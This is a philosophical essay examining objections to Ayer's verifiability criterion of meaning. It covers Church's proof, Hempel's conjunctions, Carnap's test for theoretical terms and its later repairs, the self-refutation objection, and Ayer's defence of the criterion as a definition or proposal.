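The logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review of the second edition, showed that the new definition fails too. He assumed only that there are three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. Call them O1, O2 and O3, and let S be any statement whatever. Now form a statement C:

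(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

For example, let O1 be "this is white", O2 "the clock is striking", O3 "it is raining" and S "the Absolute is lazy". C then becomes "either this isn't white and the clock is striking, or it is raining and the Absolute isn't lazy".

Church first showed that C is directly verifiable. Suppose we add O1, that this is white. The first half of C is then false, so the second half must be true, which gives us O3, that it is raining. O3 doesn't follow from O1 alone, so C passes the direct test even though it mentions the Absolute.

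Because C has passed, we may use it as a premise in an indirect test of S. If we add S, that the Absolute is lazy, the second half of C must be false. The first half must then be true, so the clock is striking, which is O2. S and C together therefore entail O2, and if O2 doesn't follow from C alone, S is indirectly verifiable.

If O2 does follow from C alone, then "O3 and not-S" must entail O2, because an "either-or" statement entails something only if each half entails it. By assumption, O3 alone doesn't entail O2. Not-S is therefore directly verifiable, because combined with the observation statement O3 it entails another observation statement, O2, that O3 alone doesn't entail.

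So for any S, either S or its negation passes. In the example, S passes, because "it is raining and the Absolute isn't lazy" doesn't entail that the clock is striking. If the negation passes instead, Ayer would have to count not-S as meaningful. He held that only a meaningful statement can be meaningfully denied, so he would have to count S as meaningful too.

The proof shows that Ayer's restriction fails because it tests each added premise as a whole, without testing its parts. C passes because of the observation statements it contains, and it can then be used to show that the metaphysical statement it also contains meets the criterion.

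### Joining a statement to nonsense

Hempel had a simpler objection. If a statement that passes the 1946 test is joined by "and" to a sentence that Ayer wanted to exclude, the combination also passes. For example, "this apple is red" passes, so "this apple is red and the Absolute is perfect" does too, because whatever follows from the first statement with permitted premises also follows from the longer one with the same premises.

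The Notre Dame notes set out an argument that the second halves of these conjunctions are meaningful too, which would be harder to accept than a few odd conjunctions. Suppose the apple is red. The conjunction is meaningful, so it is either true or false. If it is true, both halves are true. If it is false, the second half must be false, since the first is true. Either way, "the Absolute is perfect" is true or false, and so it has cognitive meaning.

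A defender of Ayer could reply that the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "if" apply only to sentences that are true or false. If "the Absolute is perfect" is neither, we can't use it in such arguments. Hempel came to accept a similar reply in defence of the strict tests of proof and refutation, after some of his students raised it in a seminar. Applied to the 1946 definition, it would also block Church's proof. But I don't think Ayer should accept it, because we would then need to know which sentences are meaningful before we could tell what entails what, and he wanted to use entailment to find out which sentences are meaningful.

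Ayer came to think that a foolproof criterion would have to wait for a satisfactory account of confirmation, that is, of when evidence supports a hypothesis. Such an account would not obviously exclude Hempel's conjunctions. If "this apple is red and the Absolute is perfect" has any probability above zero, then seeing that the apple is red raises that probability, because it rules out every case in which the apple is some other colour. A test based on whether evidence makes a statement more probable would therefore also admit the conjunction.

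### Do single sentences face experience?

By 1950 Hempel thought it useless to keep looking for a test that connects single English sentences with observation sentences. English grammar permits "the Absolute is perfect", and any such test seemed likely to accept some larger sentence containing it. He proposed specifying an artificial "empiricist language" in which nobody could form such sentences. Its vocabulary would contain logical words, words for observable characteristics, and other words that scientists introduce by means of these. An English sentence would have cognitive meaning if it could be translated into this language.

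Terms such as "electric field" and "gravitational potential" made this difficult. Physicists introduce such terms together, by laying down fundamental assumptions, deducing consequences, and connecting some of those consequences with observations. The assumptions therefore get their empirical meaning only indirectly. Hempel concluded that the meaning of a statement depends on "the totality of its logical relationships to all other statements in that language". In remarks he added later, he doubted that the notion of translation was clear enough to state the criterion, and held that significance belongs to whole systems of sentences, roughly the size of scientific theories. He also gave up on drawing a sharp line between sense and nonsense. He thought it more promising to compare systems by their simplicity, their power to explain and predict, and how well the evidence supports them, all of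 which come in degrees.

Quine argued for a similar conclusion in his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". He held that our statements about the world are tested against experience together, not one at a time. Ayer had made a similar point with the heated copper rod, but concluded only that no observation conclusively refutes a hypothesis. Quine drew a conclusion about meaning, that no set of observations belongs to one hypothesis alone, because what we should expect from a hypothesis depends on what else we believe. He still connected meaning with evidence, and Uebel notes that he was happy to call his own view a "verification theory of meaning".

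This view, known as holism, helps explain why Ayer's definitions failed, since each tried to isolate what one sentence contributes to prediction. But it makes metaphysics harder to attack. If we add "the Absolute is perfect" to a successful theory in physics, the enlarged theory makes the same predictions as before. If only whole theories have empirical meaning, the enlarged theory has it too, and we can object only that the extra sentence is superfluous. Hempel's comparisons would count against the sentence because it complicates the theory without improving its predictions. That is a reason to leave the sentence out, but it doesn't establish Ayer's stronger claim that the sentence is nonsense.

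### Carnap's test for theoretical terms

In 1956 Carnap proposed a test that judges individual terms, instead of sentences, while taking the surrounding theory into account. He divided the language of a science into observation terms and theoretical terms. The theory consists of laws, T, which contain only theoretical terms, and correspondence rules, C, which connect theoretical terms with observation terms. Roughly, a theoretical term passes if some sentence containing it affects what we can predict.

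More exactly, let K be a class of theoretical terms. A term M outside K is significant relative to K if there are a sentence about M, containing no other descriptive term, a sentence whose descriptive terms all belong to K, and an observation sentence O, such that:

- the two theoretical sentences are consistent with T and C,
- together with T and C, they entail O, and
- O does not follow if we leave out the sentence about M.

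We start with terms that pass the test without help from any others, then use those to test further terms, and so on. A term is significant if it passes at some stage. A sentence is significant if it is grammatical and all its descriptive terms are significant.

Kaplan illustrated the procedure with a miniature theory. With some letters changed and one law left out, it has these laws and rules, in which capital letters stand for observation terms:

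- Everything that is f is J.
- Everything that is g is P.
- Everything that is Q is h.
- Everything that is h is either k or not g.
- A thing is m if and only if it is n.

The term g passes without help, because "everything is g" entails "everything is P". We can then use g to test k. If everything is g and something is not k, that thing can't be h, because everything that is h is either k or not g. So it can't be Q either, and since "something is not Q" is an observation sentence, k passes too. But m and n are connected only with each other, so neither can ever pass. They are like metaphysical terms that are explained only by means of one another.

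Church's proof doesn't work against Carnap's test. Church's statement C mixes observation terms with the term being tested, and Carnap doesn't allow anyone to introduce such a mixture just for the proof. Surovell's *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication* credits Carnap with the basic strategy of testing terms before sentences. This strategy also excludes Hempel's conjunctions, such as "this apple is red and the Absolute is perfect", because they contain a term that hasn't passed the test.

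Kaplan nevertheless found two ways to upset the results. One is to add definitions. Define a thing as d1 if it is m and something is f. "Everything is d1" entails that something is f, and therefore that something is J, so d1 passes. Next define a thing as d2 if it satisfies the condition "if it is m, then something is g". If something is d1 and everything is d2, then something is m, so something is g, and therefore something is P. So d2 passes. Finally, if everything is m and something is d2, then something is P, so m passes. Yet we have only added definitions, which shouldn't give a theory new empirical content. The second definition is Berlin's invented conditional in another form.

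Kaplan admitted that Carnap had applied the test only to undefined terms, which blocks this route. He replied that one could instead add the same sentences as new laws, with d1 and d2 as undefined terms. The change would still be analytic by a criterion Carnap proposed in 1958, so the theory would still seem to have gained no content.

Kaplan's other objection works in the opposite direction. If we replace g everywhere in the theory with "g1 and g2", the theory makes the same predictions as before, but now everything that is both g1 and g2 is P. To show that g1 makes a difference, we need a sentence about g2, which hasn't yet passed the criterion. Showing that g2 makes a difference requires a sentence about g1 in the same way, so neither term can pass first. By splitting enough terms like this, Kaplan could make every theoretical term in the example fail. He called the procedure "deoccamization"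 because it multiplies entities in the way Occam's razor forbids.

### Later repairs

Richard Creath answered the splitting objection in 1976 by letting a group of terms pass together if no smaller group within it passes. On his version, g1 and g2 pass as a pair. Surovell also reports a more basic reply from James Justus, who argued in 2014 that Kaplan had simply assumed that splitting should not affect a good criterion.

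Peter Achinstein raised another problem in 1968. Suppose one theory consists of a theoretical statement and the rule "if that statement is true, the needle moves", and another consists of the same statement and "the needle moves". The two are logically equivalent, but only the first contains a rule connecting the theoretical term with observation. On Carnap's test, the term could pass or fail depending on how the theory is worded.

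In 1991, Gerhard Schurz answered by letting the term fail in both cases. He held that theoretical terms serve to unify a large body of observations. If a term only helps us deduce that one needle moves, we can drop it and just say that the needle moves. On his criterion, a term is significant only if it appears in every one of the most economical ways to state the theory's relevant consequences without losing any predictions. Surovell shows that adding this condition to Creath's criterion keeps the advantages of both.

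Surovell then objects to the result. Some terms make predictions easier to calculate but yield none that we couldn't have deduced, with more work, without them. Scientists may have good reason to use these "shortcut terms", but the terms fail every test that equates significance with predictive power. Surovell suggests abandoning the search for one general criterion and judging significance case by case. This is a sensible response to the objection, but it gives up the general rule that Ayer had hoped to use against metaphysics.

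Others returned to Ayer's definition for sentences and tried to repair it. Crispin Wright proposed replacing ordinary entailment with a stricter relation, which requires every part of the premises to be needed for the conclusion. "This apple is red and the Absolute is perfect" entails "this apple is red", but it would still do so if any other sentence replaced "the Absolute is perfect", so the stricter relation doesn't hold. Byeong-Uk Yi argued in 2001 that Wright's version also fails.

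Lutz (2014) defends a different part of Carnap's work in *Carnap on Empirical Significance*. He considers Carnap's tests for terms almost trivial and sees no clear relation between them and the significance of sentences. But he argues that Carnap's tests for sentences led to a successful criterion once Carnap found a way to separate what a theory claims about the world from what it stipulates about its words.

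To separate them, we replace all the theoretical terms in a theory with variables. The result, called a Ramsey sentence after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is the claim that some things or properties are related to one another and to our observations in the way the theory describes. It has the same observational consequences as the original theory. The Carnap sentence adds that if there are any such things, the theory is true of the things its theoretical terms stand for. Carnap treated this conditional as analytic because it only fixes how we use the theoretical terms. Lutz argues that, under the assumptions this approach needs, a sentence is verifiable exactly when it is falsifiable, and exactly when we can translate it into the observation language. The criterion depends on a very broad notion of an observation sentence, which Carnap would not have accepted earlier in his career.

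Lutz's account also makes metaphysical sentences analytic instead of meaningless. This would make Hempel's conjunctions much less harmful, because adding an analytic truth to "this apple is red" doesn't change what it tells us about the world. But Ayer had said that metaphysical sentences are neither true nor false. Lutz's account implies only that they tell us nothing about the world, which Ayer also believed of arithmetic without calling it nonsense.

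### Whether the search is over

The American philosopher Scott Soames wrote in 2003 that when Ayer's second definition failed, philosophers effectively stopped trying to base a criterion of meaning on strong or weak verifiability. Uebel replies that the discussion is still open, though he admits that it is "not high on the current agenda". He points out that Soames's history leaves out Carnap's 1956 criterion and Wright's amendment. It also leaves out the physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank, a member of the Vienna Circle who in the 1950s turned from formal definitions to examples of how scientists test their claims.

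Soames's statement is historically wrong, because people went on trying for decades to state the criterion exactly. Church's proof refutes one definition but doesn't apply to Carnap's test, so it doesn't show that every criterion must fail. Justus similarly complains that philosophers have judged the whole project mainly by the faults of Ayer's two attempts.

Soames describes Ayer's aim more accurately. Ayer wanted a rule that a critic could use to show that a sentence of Bradley's was nonsense. Carnap's later tests apply only to a theory already written out in a formal language, with its laws and correspondence rules stated. Bradley left no such theory, so the critic would first have to translate him, and Bradley's admirers could always call the translation unfair. Lutz finds this problem in Carnap's early attack on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. To show that "the Nothing itself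 nothings" had no correct translation, Carnap had to interpret the text and argue about how Heidegger was using the word "nothing".

Whether a sentence counts as meaningful also depends on which formal language the critic chooses. Carnap's earlier approach would have made "this stone is now thinking about Vienna" meaningless. By 1937 he preferred to construct the language of science so that it included such a sentence, and to count it as false.

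## Does the criterion fail its own test?

Church's proof and Hempel's conjunctions defeat particular wordings of the verifiability criterion, so a better wording might escape them. The self-refutation objection applies to any wording, because it concerns what kind of statement the criterion itself is. As a numbered argument, it runs:

1. The criterion applies to every sentence that anyone puts forward as true, including the sentence that states the criterion.
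2. That sentence is not analytic.
3. No possible observation bears on whether that sentence is true.
4. So, by the criterion, that sentence has no cognitive meaning and is neither true nor false.
5. Nobody can correctly assert a sentence that is neither true nor false.
6. So nobody can correctly assert the criterion.

Ayer knew an older version of this complaint. Bradley had written that anyone ready to prove metaphysics impossible is "a brother metaphysician" with a rival theory of his own. Ayer thought this might trouble Kant, who made claims about the limits of the human mind, but not him, because he was stating a rule about which sentences have literal meaning and pointing out that the metaphysician's sentences break it. He denied that this obliged him "to talk nonsense", but his critics asked where the rule came from.

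In 1934 Carnap imagined an opponent saying, "You positivists and antimetaphysicians yourselves cut off the branch on which you sit". Franco (2023) reports a suggestion that the objection first appeared in English in 1937, in the British philosopher A. C. Ewing's paper "Meaninglessness". That date seems slightly too late, because Carnap's article had already come out in English and Weinberg (1936) had pressed the objection at some length in *An Examination of Logical Positivism*.

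The fifth step is hard to dispute as long as "assert" means putting something forward as true. "Shut the door" is neither true nor false, and people use it successfully, but nobody asserts it. Later defenders relied on this when they called the criterion a proposal or an expression of attitude. Anyone who wants the criterion to be true, however, must reject one of the first three premises.

### If it describes how people talk

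One reading of the criterion is that it is an empirical claim about how people use the word "meaningful". Ayer later thought that both Ewing and W. T. Stace, in *Positivism* (1944), had read it this way. They had some reason to, since Schlick called the principle "a simple statement of the way in which meaning is actually assigned", both in science and in everyday life (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*).

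On this reading the criterion has cognitive meaning, because observations of speakers bear on it, so it doesn't refute itself. But it looks false. If a linguist asked people which sentences on a list make sense and could be true or false, most would surely include "God created the world", and so would many who think no observation could ever settle the matter. Believers and atheists argue about it as they would about any other question of fact.

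A positivist could reply that people are bad judges of whether a sentence has cognitive meaning, because they mistake the feeling it gives them for meaning. That is possible, since people are often wrong about their own language. But the positivist needs independent evidence that they are wrong in this case. If he discounts their answer only because no observation bears on the sentence, he is using the criterion to choose the evidence for the criterion. No survey could then count against it, and it would no longer be an empirical claim.

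He might do better to start with sentences that everyone agrees are meaningful, such as "there is milk in the fridge". If observations bear on all of these, he could treat the criterion as a well-supported hypothesis and use it to settle disputed cases. Chemists do something similar when they classify iron pyrites as fool's gold, however much it looks like real gold. But other hypotheses fit the agreed cases equally well, so those cases alone can't settle which hypothesis to apply to the disputed ones. According to *Verifiability Principle*, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein's later work came to hold that a sentence is meaningful if its words follow the rules of the language. On that hypothesis, the sentence about milk is still meaningful, but the positivist's conclusion that sentences about God are meaningless doesn't follow.

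Ayer wanted to show that metaphysical sentences are "necessarily devoid of literal significance", but even a successful survey of usage could only make it probable that any given one is. He had also criticised Kant for making the impossibility of metaphysics a matter of fact instead of logic. If the criterion reports a fact about English speakers, Ayer has done much the same thing.

### If it is true by definition

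In the preface to *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer instead held that the propositions of philosophy are "linguistically necessary, and so analytic". If the criterion is one of them, it again meets its own standard, and the second premise of the objection is false.

We can check this with Ayer's own test, which is whether anyone can deny the statement without contradiction. Someone who says "he is a married bachelor" contradicts himself, and we would suspect that he doesn't know what one of the words means. Someone who says "this sentence is meaningful, although no possible observation bears on it" doesn't seem to be making that kind of mistake, and Ewing, Bradley and most theologians knew what "meaningful" means in English.

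A contradiction can be hard to see, though. *Verificationism Revisited*, which defends a broader version of the doctrine, notes that analytic truths need not be trivial, since philosophers argue endlessly over whether a proposed analysis of a concept is correct. The answer in Ayer's multiplication example is not obvious either, but anyone who doubts it can work it out from rules they already accept. The positivists had no comparable way to derive the criterion from what everyone means by "meaningful." It could still be an unobvious analytic truth, but that possibility gives the metaphysician no reason to accept the criterion.

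A positivist can avoid the argument about English by defining a language in which "meaningful" means "analytic or open to some possible observation". The criterion is analytic in that language. Uebel thinks Ayer confused matters because, unlike Carnap, he barely indicated that a statement is analytic only relative to a particular language. Specifying the language makes clear that the metaphysician has lost little. If a vegetarian defines "food" to exclude meat, it follows that steak is not food, but we learn nothing about steak. Likewise, Bradley could agree that his remark about the Absolute is not "meaningful" in the new sense and still maintain that it is true.

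Ayer's account of analytic statements makes this difficulty worse. He said they "simply record our determination to use symbols in a certain fashion". Bradley had not decided to use "meaningful" as Ayer did, and a record of other people's decisions does not bind him, so he would need a reason to join them. Ayer offered one in 1946, when he called the criterion a definition but not an arbitrary one. Carnap offered a different kind of reason when he recommended it as a proposal.

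### If it is neither

The remaining possibility is that the criterion is neither analytic nor empirical, and is therefore senseless by its own standard. Wittgenstein had accepted a similar result for his own book, the *Tractatus*. He held that a proposition pictures a possible arrangement of things in the world. A picture can't also depict the relation that makes it a picture of those things, and he thought a proposition likewise shows how it represents the world but cannot state it. The *Tractatus* consists largely of attempts to state how language relates to the world, so he concluded that anyone who understood him would finally recognise its sentences as nonsensical. He compared them to a ladder that the reader should throw away after climbing it.

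Schlick adopted much of this view. He held that philosophy is the activity of clarifying meanings, that the sciences discover what is true, and that there are no further, philosophical truths. This made the principle of verification hard to classify. Uebel explains that Schlick had to treat it as an "elucidation", Wittgenstein's word for remarks that clarify without stating anything. Schlick also insisted that it was a truism and did not deserve to be called a theory.

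It is hard to see how the criterion could be both a truism and an elucidation that states nothing. If it is a truism, it is true, and we can ask whether it is true because of the meanings of its words or because of how people speak. If it states nothing, it can't be a truism, and it can't contradict a metaphysician either. Someone might still use it to clarify, as a parent might teach a child the word "red" by pointing at a tomato. But pointing works because the child comes to use the word as the parent does, and the criterion didn't change how Bradley's admirers spoke. They kept talking about the Absolute after hearing it.

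Neurath saw the problem early. He objected that Wittgenstein's elucidations were metaphysics while the Circle was still reading the *Tractatus* together, and he published his objections from 1931 on. Ayer wrote in 1959 that the Vienna Circle "tended to ignore this difficulty", but Uebel calls that claim misleading at best.

Weinberg argued that the Circle could not work within Wittgenstein's limits on what language can express. His example was the sentence "'Red' is a colour-word". To verify it, we might check that "blue" could replace "red" in every proposition containing "red" without producing nonsense. Nobody could finish that task, and it would presuppose that we can somehow intuit the structure the propositions share. If we instead looked at a few examples and saw that "red" and "blue" behave alike, we would again be relying on intuition. So the sentence has no method of verification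 and is a pseudo-proposition. Weinberg counted "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification" as nonsense too, because it is also a sentence about language. He concluded that logical positivism "cannot eliminate metaphysics without destroying itself".

Weinberg also considered the reply that some nonsense is important. According to this reply, "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves" contains meaningless words, whereas the positivist's sentences try to say what can only be shown, and so may help us to see it. Weinberg called this an evasion, because anyone who distinguishes two kinds of nonsense has to say how they differ, and on Wittgenstein's principles nobody can say anything meaningful about nonsense. Ayer could hardly have used this reply anyway, since he had dismissed it as a hedge when other positivists applied it to scientific laws.

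Weinberg's argument about "red" relies heavily on Wittgenstein's ban on talk about language. Without the ban, "'Red' is a colour-word" is an ordinary statement that a lexicographer can check by observing how English speakers use the word. Carnap had already rejected the ban in 1932, so the argument is much stronger against Schlick and Waismann than against him. The general objection doesn't depend on the ban, only on the premises that the criterion is neither analytic nor empirical. Weinberg still believed that the rejection of metaphysics was fundamentally sound. He thought one could show that no experiment could establish or refute metaphysical claims, which is a weaker charge than meaninglessness but doesn't refute itself.

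The ladder image is much older than Wittgenstein. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used it to defend a seemingly self-undermining proof that nothing can be proved. *Verificationism Revisited* objects that we can kick away a ladder only if we have something else to stand on. Once a reader gives up the criterion as nonsense, nothing supports the verdict that Bradley was talking nonsense. The reader may have lost the taste for metaphysics, and Wittgenstein might have been content with that, but it doesn't show that metaphysics is meaningless.

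A sceptic has a better defence. He can show that his opponent's premises lead to doubt without accepting those premises himself. The positivist can't argue this way, because his argument depends on the verifiability criterion, which the metaphysician never accepted.

### What kind of failure this is

The criterion implies nothing about its own status unless we also assume that it is neither analytic nor empirical. It then follows that the criterion is neither true nor false. "Self-refuting" is therefore not quite the right term, because it suggests that the criterion implies its own falsity. That description fits "It is raining and it is not raining," which is false because of its form, and "No English sentence contains more than three words," which is itself a counterexample to what it claims.

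This still prevents the criterion from being true. If it were true, it would be meaningless, and a meaningless sentence isn't true. A critic who doesn't accept the criterion can add that if the sentence is meaningful, it is false, because it is neither analytic nor empirical and the criterion rules out meaningful sentences of that kind. Given the two assumptions, then, the criterion is either false or meaningless.

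Someone who accepts the criterion has to choose "meaningless". But the denial of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless, so he can't say that Ewing is wrong, or even state their disagreement.

The result does not show that Bradley's remark about the Absolute has a meaning, because it might be nonsense for some other reason. Anyone can still ask what observations would bear on a sentence, and set the sentence aside if there are none. Following this policy doesn't require believing a theory of meaning. But the positivist is no longer entitled to say that the sentences he sets aside are meaningless.

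Ayer's criterion has to meet its own standard to be true, because a meaningless statement can't be true. One might object that criteria don't normally have to meet their own standards. *Verificationism Revisited* points out that a standard of beauty need not be beautiful, and suggests that Popper's test for whether a theory is scientific need not itself be a scientific theory. The beauty example differs from Ayer's criterion because an ugly statement of what makes things beautiful can still be true.

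### Russell's milder charge

Bertrand Russell made a related argument against empiricism, the view that our knowledge of the world depends on experience. An empiricist has to accept some general statement about how all such knowledge depends on experience, but Russell thought that experience could not establish such a statement. He concluded that although empiricism may be true, "it cannot, if true, be known to be so" (*An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth*, 1940, quoted in Melogno, *Verificationism and Self-Refutation*, 2014).

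Russell also called this self-refutation, but it is less damaging than the objection to Ayer, because a statement can be true even if nobody can know it. For example, it may be true that nobody will ever know what Caesar dreamed the night before he died, and there may be other truths about our ignorance that we can't even establish. Russell's empiricist can therefore be right about empiricism, though he has to admit that he is guessing. If the objection to Ayer succeeds, the criterion is meaningless by its own standard, so the positivist has no belief that could be true.

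In 1941, the American philosopher A. Cornelius Benjamin replied that Russell's conclusion depends on what "known" means. If it means "known beyond any reasonable doubt", we know only things like "this is red" and a few memories, and we don't know that empiricism is true. But we don't know about molecules in that sense either. Scientists accept molecules because the hypothesis that they exist explains surface tension, the formation of solutions and the expansion of heated bodies. Benjamin thought we could accept empiricism in the same way, as the most plausible hypothesis about how people acquire knowledge.

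Melogno finds this reply weak. He argues that if empiricism is a hypothesis like those of science, it falls under its own principle and the original problem returns. That seems too quick, because falling under a principle is a problem only for something that fails to satisfy it. Benjamin holds that empiricism does satisfy it. We can observe how people come to know things, and what we observe could support empiricism or count against it. It would count against empiricism if some people regularly described distant events correctly without any contact with them, and nobody could trace their success to the senses. Benjamin's reply seems adequate for a modest empiricism about where knowledge comes from. It doesn't help the verifiability criterion much, since evidence about how people acquire knowledge doesn't show that a sentence nobody could ever come to know is meaningless.

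### Exempting the criterion

The other reply is to reject the first premise and say that the criterion does not apply to itself. Sextus also tried this. He said that when we call Zeus the father of gods and men, we don't mean that Zeus is his own father, and likewise, when we argue that nothing can be proved, we tacitly exclude that argument. *Verifiability Principle* reports a more recent version, on which a criterion for a class of statements cannot have the same status as the statements it sorts. For example, the principle of causality picks out causal statements but is not itself a causal statement. That is true, but the principle doesn't have to be causal in order to be true, whereas the criterion does have to be meaningful.

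Melogno gives a better argument for the exemption by separating a language from talk about it. A Latin grammar written in English states rules for Latin sentences, and nobody expects the English sentences to obey them. Logicians call the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. If the criterion belongs to the metalanguage and applies only to sentences of the object language, it doesn't apply to itself. Melogno concludes that the self-refutation objection confuses the two levels.

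Russell had suggested a hierarchy of languages in his introduction to the *Tractatus*. In 1940 he discussed the law that no proposition is both true and false, which seems to apply to itself. If it does, "that law is not both true and false" is a new proposition to which the law must also apply, and so on without end. Russell's solution was to treat the law as an abbreviation for infinitely many statements about particular propositions, instead of as one more proposition. Melogno reasonably asks why Russell did not allow empiricists the same device. But an infinite list of verdicts on particular sentences would still include a verdict on Bradley's sentence, and we could ask whether that verdict is analytic or empirical, just as we asked about the criterion.

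The levels reply has a similar weakness. It shows that the criterion doesn't apply to itself, but not that the criterion is meaningful. If the metalanguage has a criterion of the same kind, then the sentence stating the first criterion must be analytic or empirical in the metalanguage, and the difficulties of those two readings return. If the metalanguage has no such criterion, then it contains at least one meaningful sentence that is neither analytic nor empirical, and Bradley could reasonably ask to state his metaphysics in that language. Carnap, on whom Melogno relies, said that the results of logical analysis were partly analytic and partly empirical. He did not claim that talk about language forms a third class.

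The philosopher Gustav Bergmann put the reply to a more modest use in 1951. He proposed to construct an ideal language for clearing up philosophical puzzles, and to discuss it in everyday English. The criterion would be part of that discussion, as a report that he could build a satisfactory language in which he had to interpret only words for what people can immediately observe. Bergmann saw that if the ideal language could express everything worth saying, it would also have to express "observable" and "meaningful", and the circularity might return. He answered that he used such words only in their ordinary sense when he talked about the ideal language. That may well protect his procedure from circularity. But "God created the world" appears to be meaningful in the ordinary sense, so the procedure gives him no ground for denying that it is meaningful in that sense.

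A defender could instead limit the criterion to claims about what really exists. On this version, the claim that an external world exists over and above everything we expect to experience is meaningless, because it makes no difference to what we expect. The test doesn't apply to mathematics or to statements about meaning. The criterion is itself a statement about meaning, not a claim that something exists, so it isn't meaningless by its own test.

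One could quibble that the restricted criterion does make a claim about existence, since it implies that there are no meaningful existence claims of the excluded kind. The defender can answer that this is the everyday "there are no", as in "there are no eggs left". The more serious problem is justifying the restriction. If claims about existence are meaningless because they make no difference to what anyone expects, then so is every other sentence that makes no difference, including the criterion. The defender needs a reason specific to existence, for instance that nobody has managed to explain what "really" adds to "exists". That might be a good reason, but it would then replace the criterion as the main ground for rejecting these claims, and it would not rule out many of the other sentences the positivists wanted to exclude, such as "beauty is significant form".

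*Verificationism Revisited* also argues that anyone who exempts the old criterion from its own test must explain why other statements can't be meaningful without being analytic or empirical. It proposes a broader criterion, under which a statement is meaningful if and only if it is logically possible to have a justified opinion about whether it is true. The justification may come from thought experiments, simplicity or intuitions about language as well as from observation. This criterion plausibly passes its own test, because philosophers can argue for and against it as they do with any other doctrine. They can argue about realism and phenomenalism in the same way, so the paper counts both as meaningful.

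## The criterion as a definition or a proposal

In 1946 Ayer told critics who had read the verifiability criterion as an empirical hypothesis that he meant it as a definition. If it is only a definition, it escapes the self-refutation objection, which applies only to claims put forward as true. Someone who stipulates what a word will mean isn't describing anything, so nobody can accuse them of a mistake. Critics can still argue that the definition is a bad one, or ask why they should adopt it.

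### Ayer's definition

Ayer said that his definition was "not supposed to be entirely arbitrary". He admitted that people use the word "meaning" in several senses, and that in some of them a metaphysical statement has a meaning. He claimed only that the word has at least one proper use on which such a statement has none. He called this "literal meaning", a phrase he conceded was perhaps tendentious. Other people were free to adopt other criteria, and a statement that passed one of these might be intelligible in some ordinary sense. But if it failed his own criterion, he thought, nobody could understand it the way they understand scientific hypotheses and common-sense statements.

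The definition therefore rests on a comparison. Someone who understands "the boiler is leaking" has some idea of what she would find if she looked, but someone who reads Bradley's claim that the Absolute is incapable of progress gets no such idea. Ayer was probably right about this difference, but Bradley could have agreed with him. Ayer also wanted to say that Bradley's sentence is neither true nor false, and the comparison doesn't show that. He already accepted that arithmetic is true, though it gives us no idea of what we would find if we looked. So a sentence can be true without being like a scientific hypothesis, and Ayer needed a reason for allowing this exception and no others.

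The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related complaint in 1965, which Uebel quotes. Putnam thought it "disingenuous" to defend the criterion as a clarification of the customary notion of meaning, because it can rule out metaphysics and theology only by departing from that notion. Uebel replies that Putnam overlooks how much the positivists were concerned with the language of science. This reply would help a definition limited to scientific language, but Ayer's covered everything anyone puts forward as a statement of fact.

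Ayer admitted that he had come to think it unlikely that any metaphysician would accept his definition. He would still defend the criterion as a "methodological principle", but he thought that to eliminate metaphysics it needed support from detailed analyses of particular metaphysical arguments.

Ayer later suggested what such an analysis might look like. The British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart had argued that time is unreal. Ayer thought this claim "grotesquely false" if it means that nothing ever happens, so we have to look at McTaggart's argument to see what he meant. McTaggart was puzzled by the passage of time. Every event is first future, then present and then past, and he tried to prove that this leads to a vicious infinite regress. Ayer considered the proof invalid, but he thought that working out what is wrong with it might help us understand our own talk about time better.

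This seems a sensible way to treat McTaggart, but it hardly depends on the criterion. The critic has to find the faulty step in the proof, and he could do that without any view about verification. At most, the criterion gave him a reason to suspect the proof.

### The debate with Copleston

On 13 June 1949, Ayer debated logical positivism on the BBC with F. C. Copleston, a Catholic priest and historian of philosophy. Beach reprints the opening of the debate in *What is Analytic Philosophy (Logical Positivism)?*. Ayer began by calling logical positivism "a certain technique", or a kind of attitude towards philosophical problems, rather than a system of philosophy. He then divided propositions into formal and empirical ones, much as he had in his book, and said that these two classes cover all speculative knowledge.

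Copleston thought analysis was very useful for making people say what they mean by words like "progressive" and "freedom", but he objected to the claim that philosophers should do nothing else. He argued that anyone who says what philosophy is has already taken a philosophical position, and that anyone who divides significant propositions as Ayer did is claiming that there are no necessary truths except formal ones. He said that requiring metaphysical propositions to be verifiable in the same way as scientific hypotheses amounted to requiring that metaphysics "should not be metaphysics". In his view, the supposedly neutral technique presupposed positivism.

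Ayer agreed that his position was philosophical, but denied that it was metaphysical. He said that people have to decide what to call "philosophy", and that his own answer at least saved philosophical statements from being meaningless or trivial. He added that he didn't suppose either he or his opponent wanted to quarrel about the use of a word.

That was a fair answer to the remark about defining philosophy, but it didn't defend the division of propositions. Copleston then said that metaphysics opens the mind to the transcendent, which he compared to removing the ceiling from a room. Ayer replied that he held the principle of verification, and could not follow Copleston because whether such statements were true or false made no difference to anyone's experience. He was using the criterion as a reason to reject what Copleston had said, but a definition can't serve as such a reason when the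 other person hasn't adopted it.

Ayer and Copleston had similar trouble with the phrase "limits of science". Ayer could take it to mean only that scientists have more to discover, as physicists did in the seventeenth century. Copleston meant that biochemists and psychologists, however much they discover, will never give an exhaustive account of a human being. That claim had no obvious place in Ayer's classification. This shows that Ayer was taking a position, as he had granted, so he couldn't present the technique as something both sides might use to settle their dispute. It doesn't show that his position was mistaken.

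### Why adopt the convention?

Ayer returned to Copleston's question in his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), where he wrote that the Vienna Circle had adopted the verification principle "as a convention". He thought their work was partly descriptive, since they set out conditions that ordinary informative statements do satisfy and tried to explain how the statements of logic and mathematics work. It became prescriptive when they suggested that people should regard only statements of these two kinds as true or false, and only what is true or false as literally meaningful.

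Ayer asked why anyone should accept the criterion as a prescription. He thought the positivists had proved at most that metaphysical statements belong in a different category from the laws of logic, scientific hypotheses, historical narratives and everyday descriptions. It doesn't follow that metaphysical statements are neither true nor false, he wrote, "unless one makes it follow". In his view, whether to make it follow depends on whether the difference is sharp enough that marking it by denying these statements a truth value is useful.

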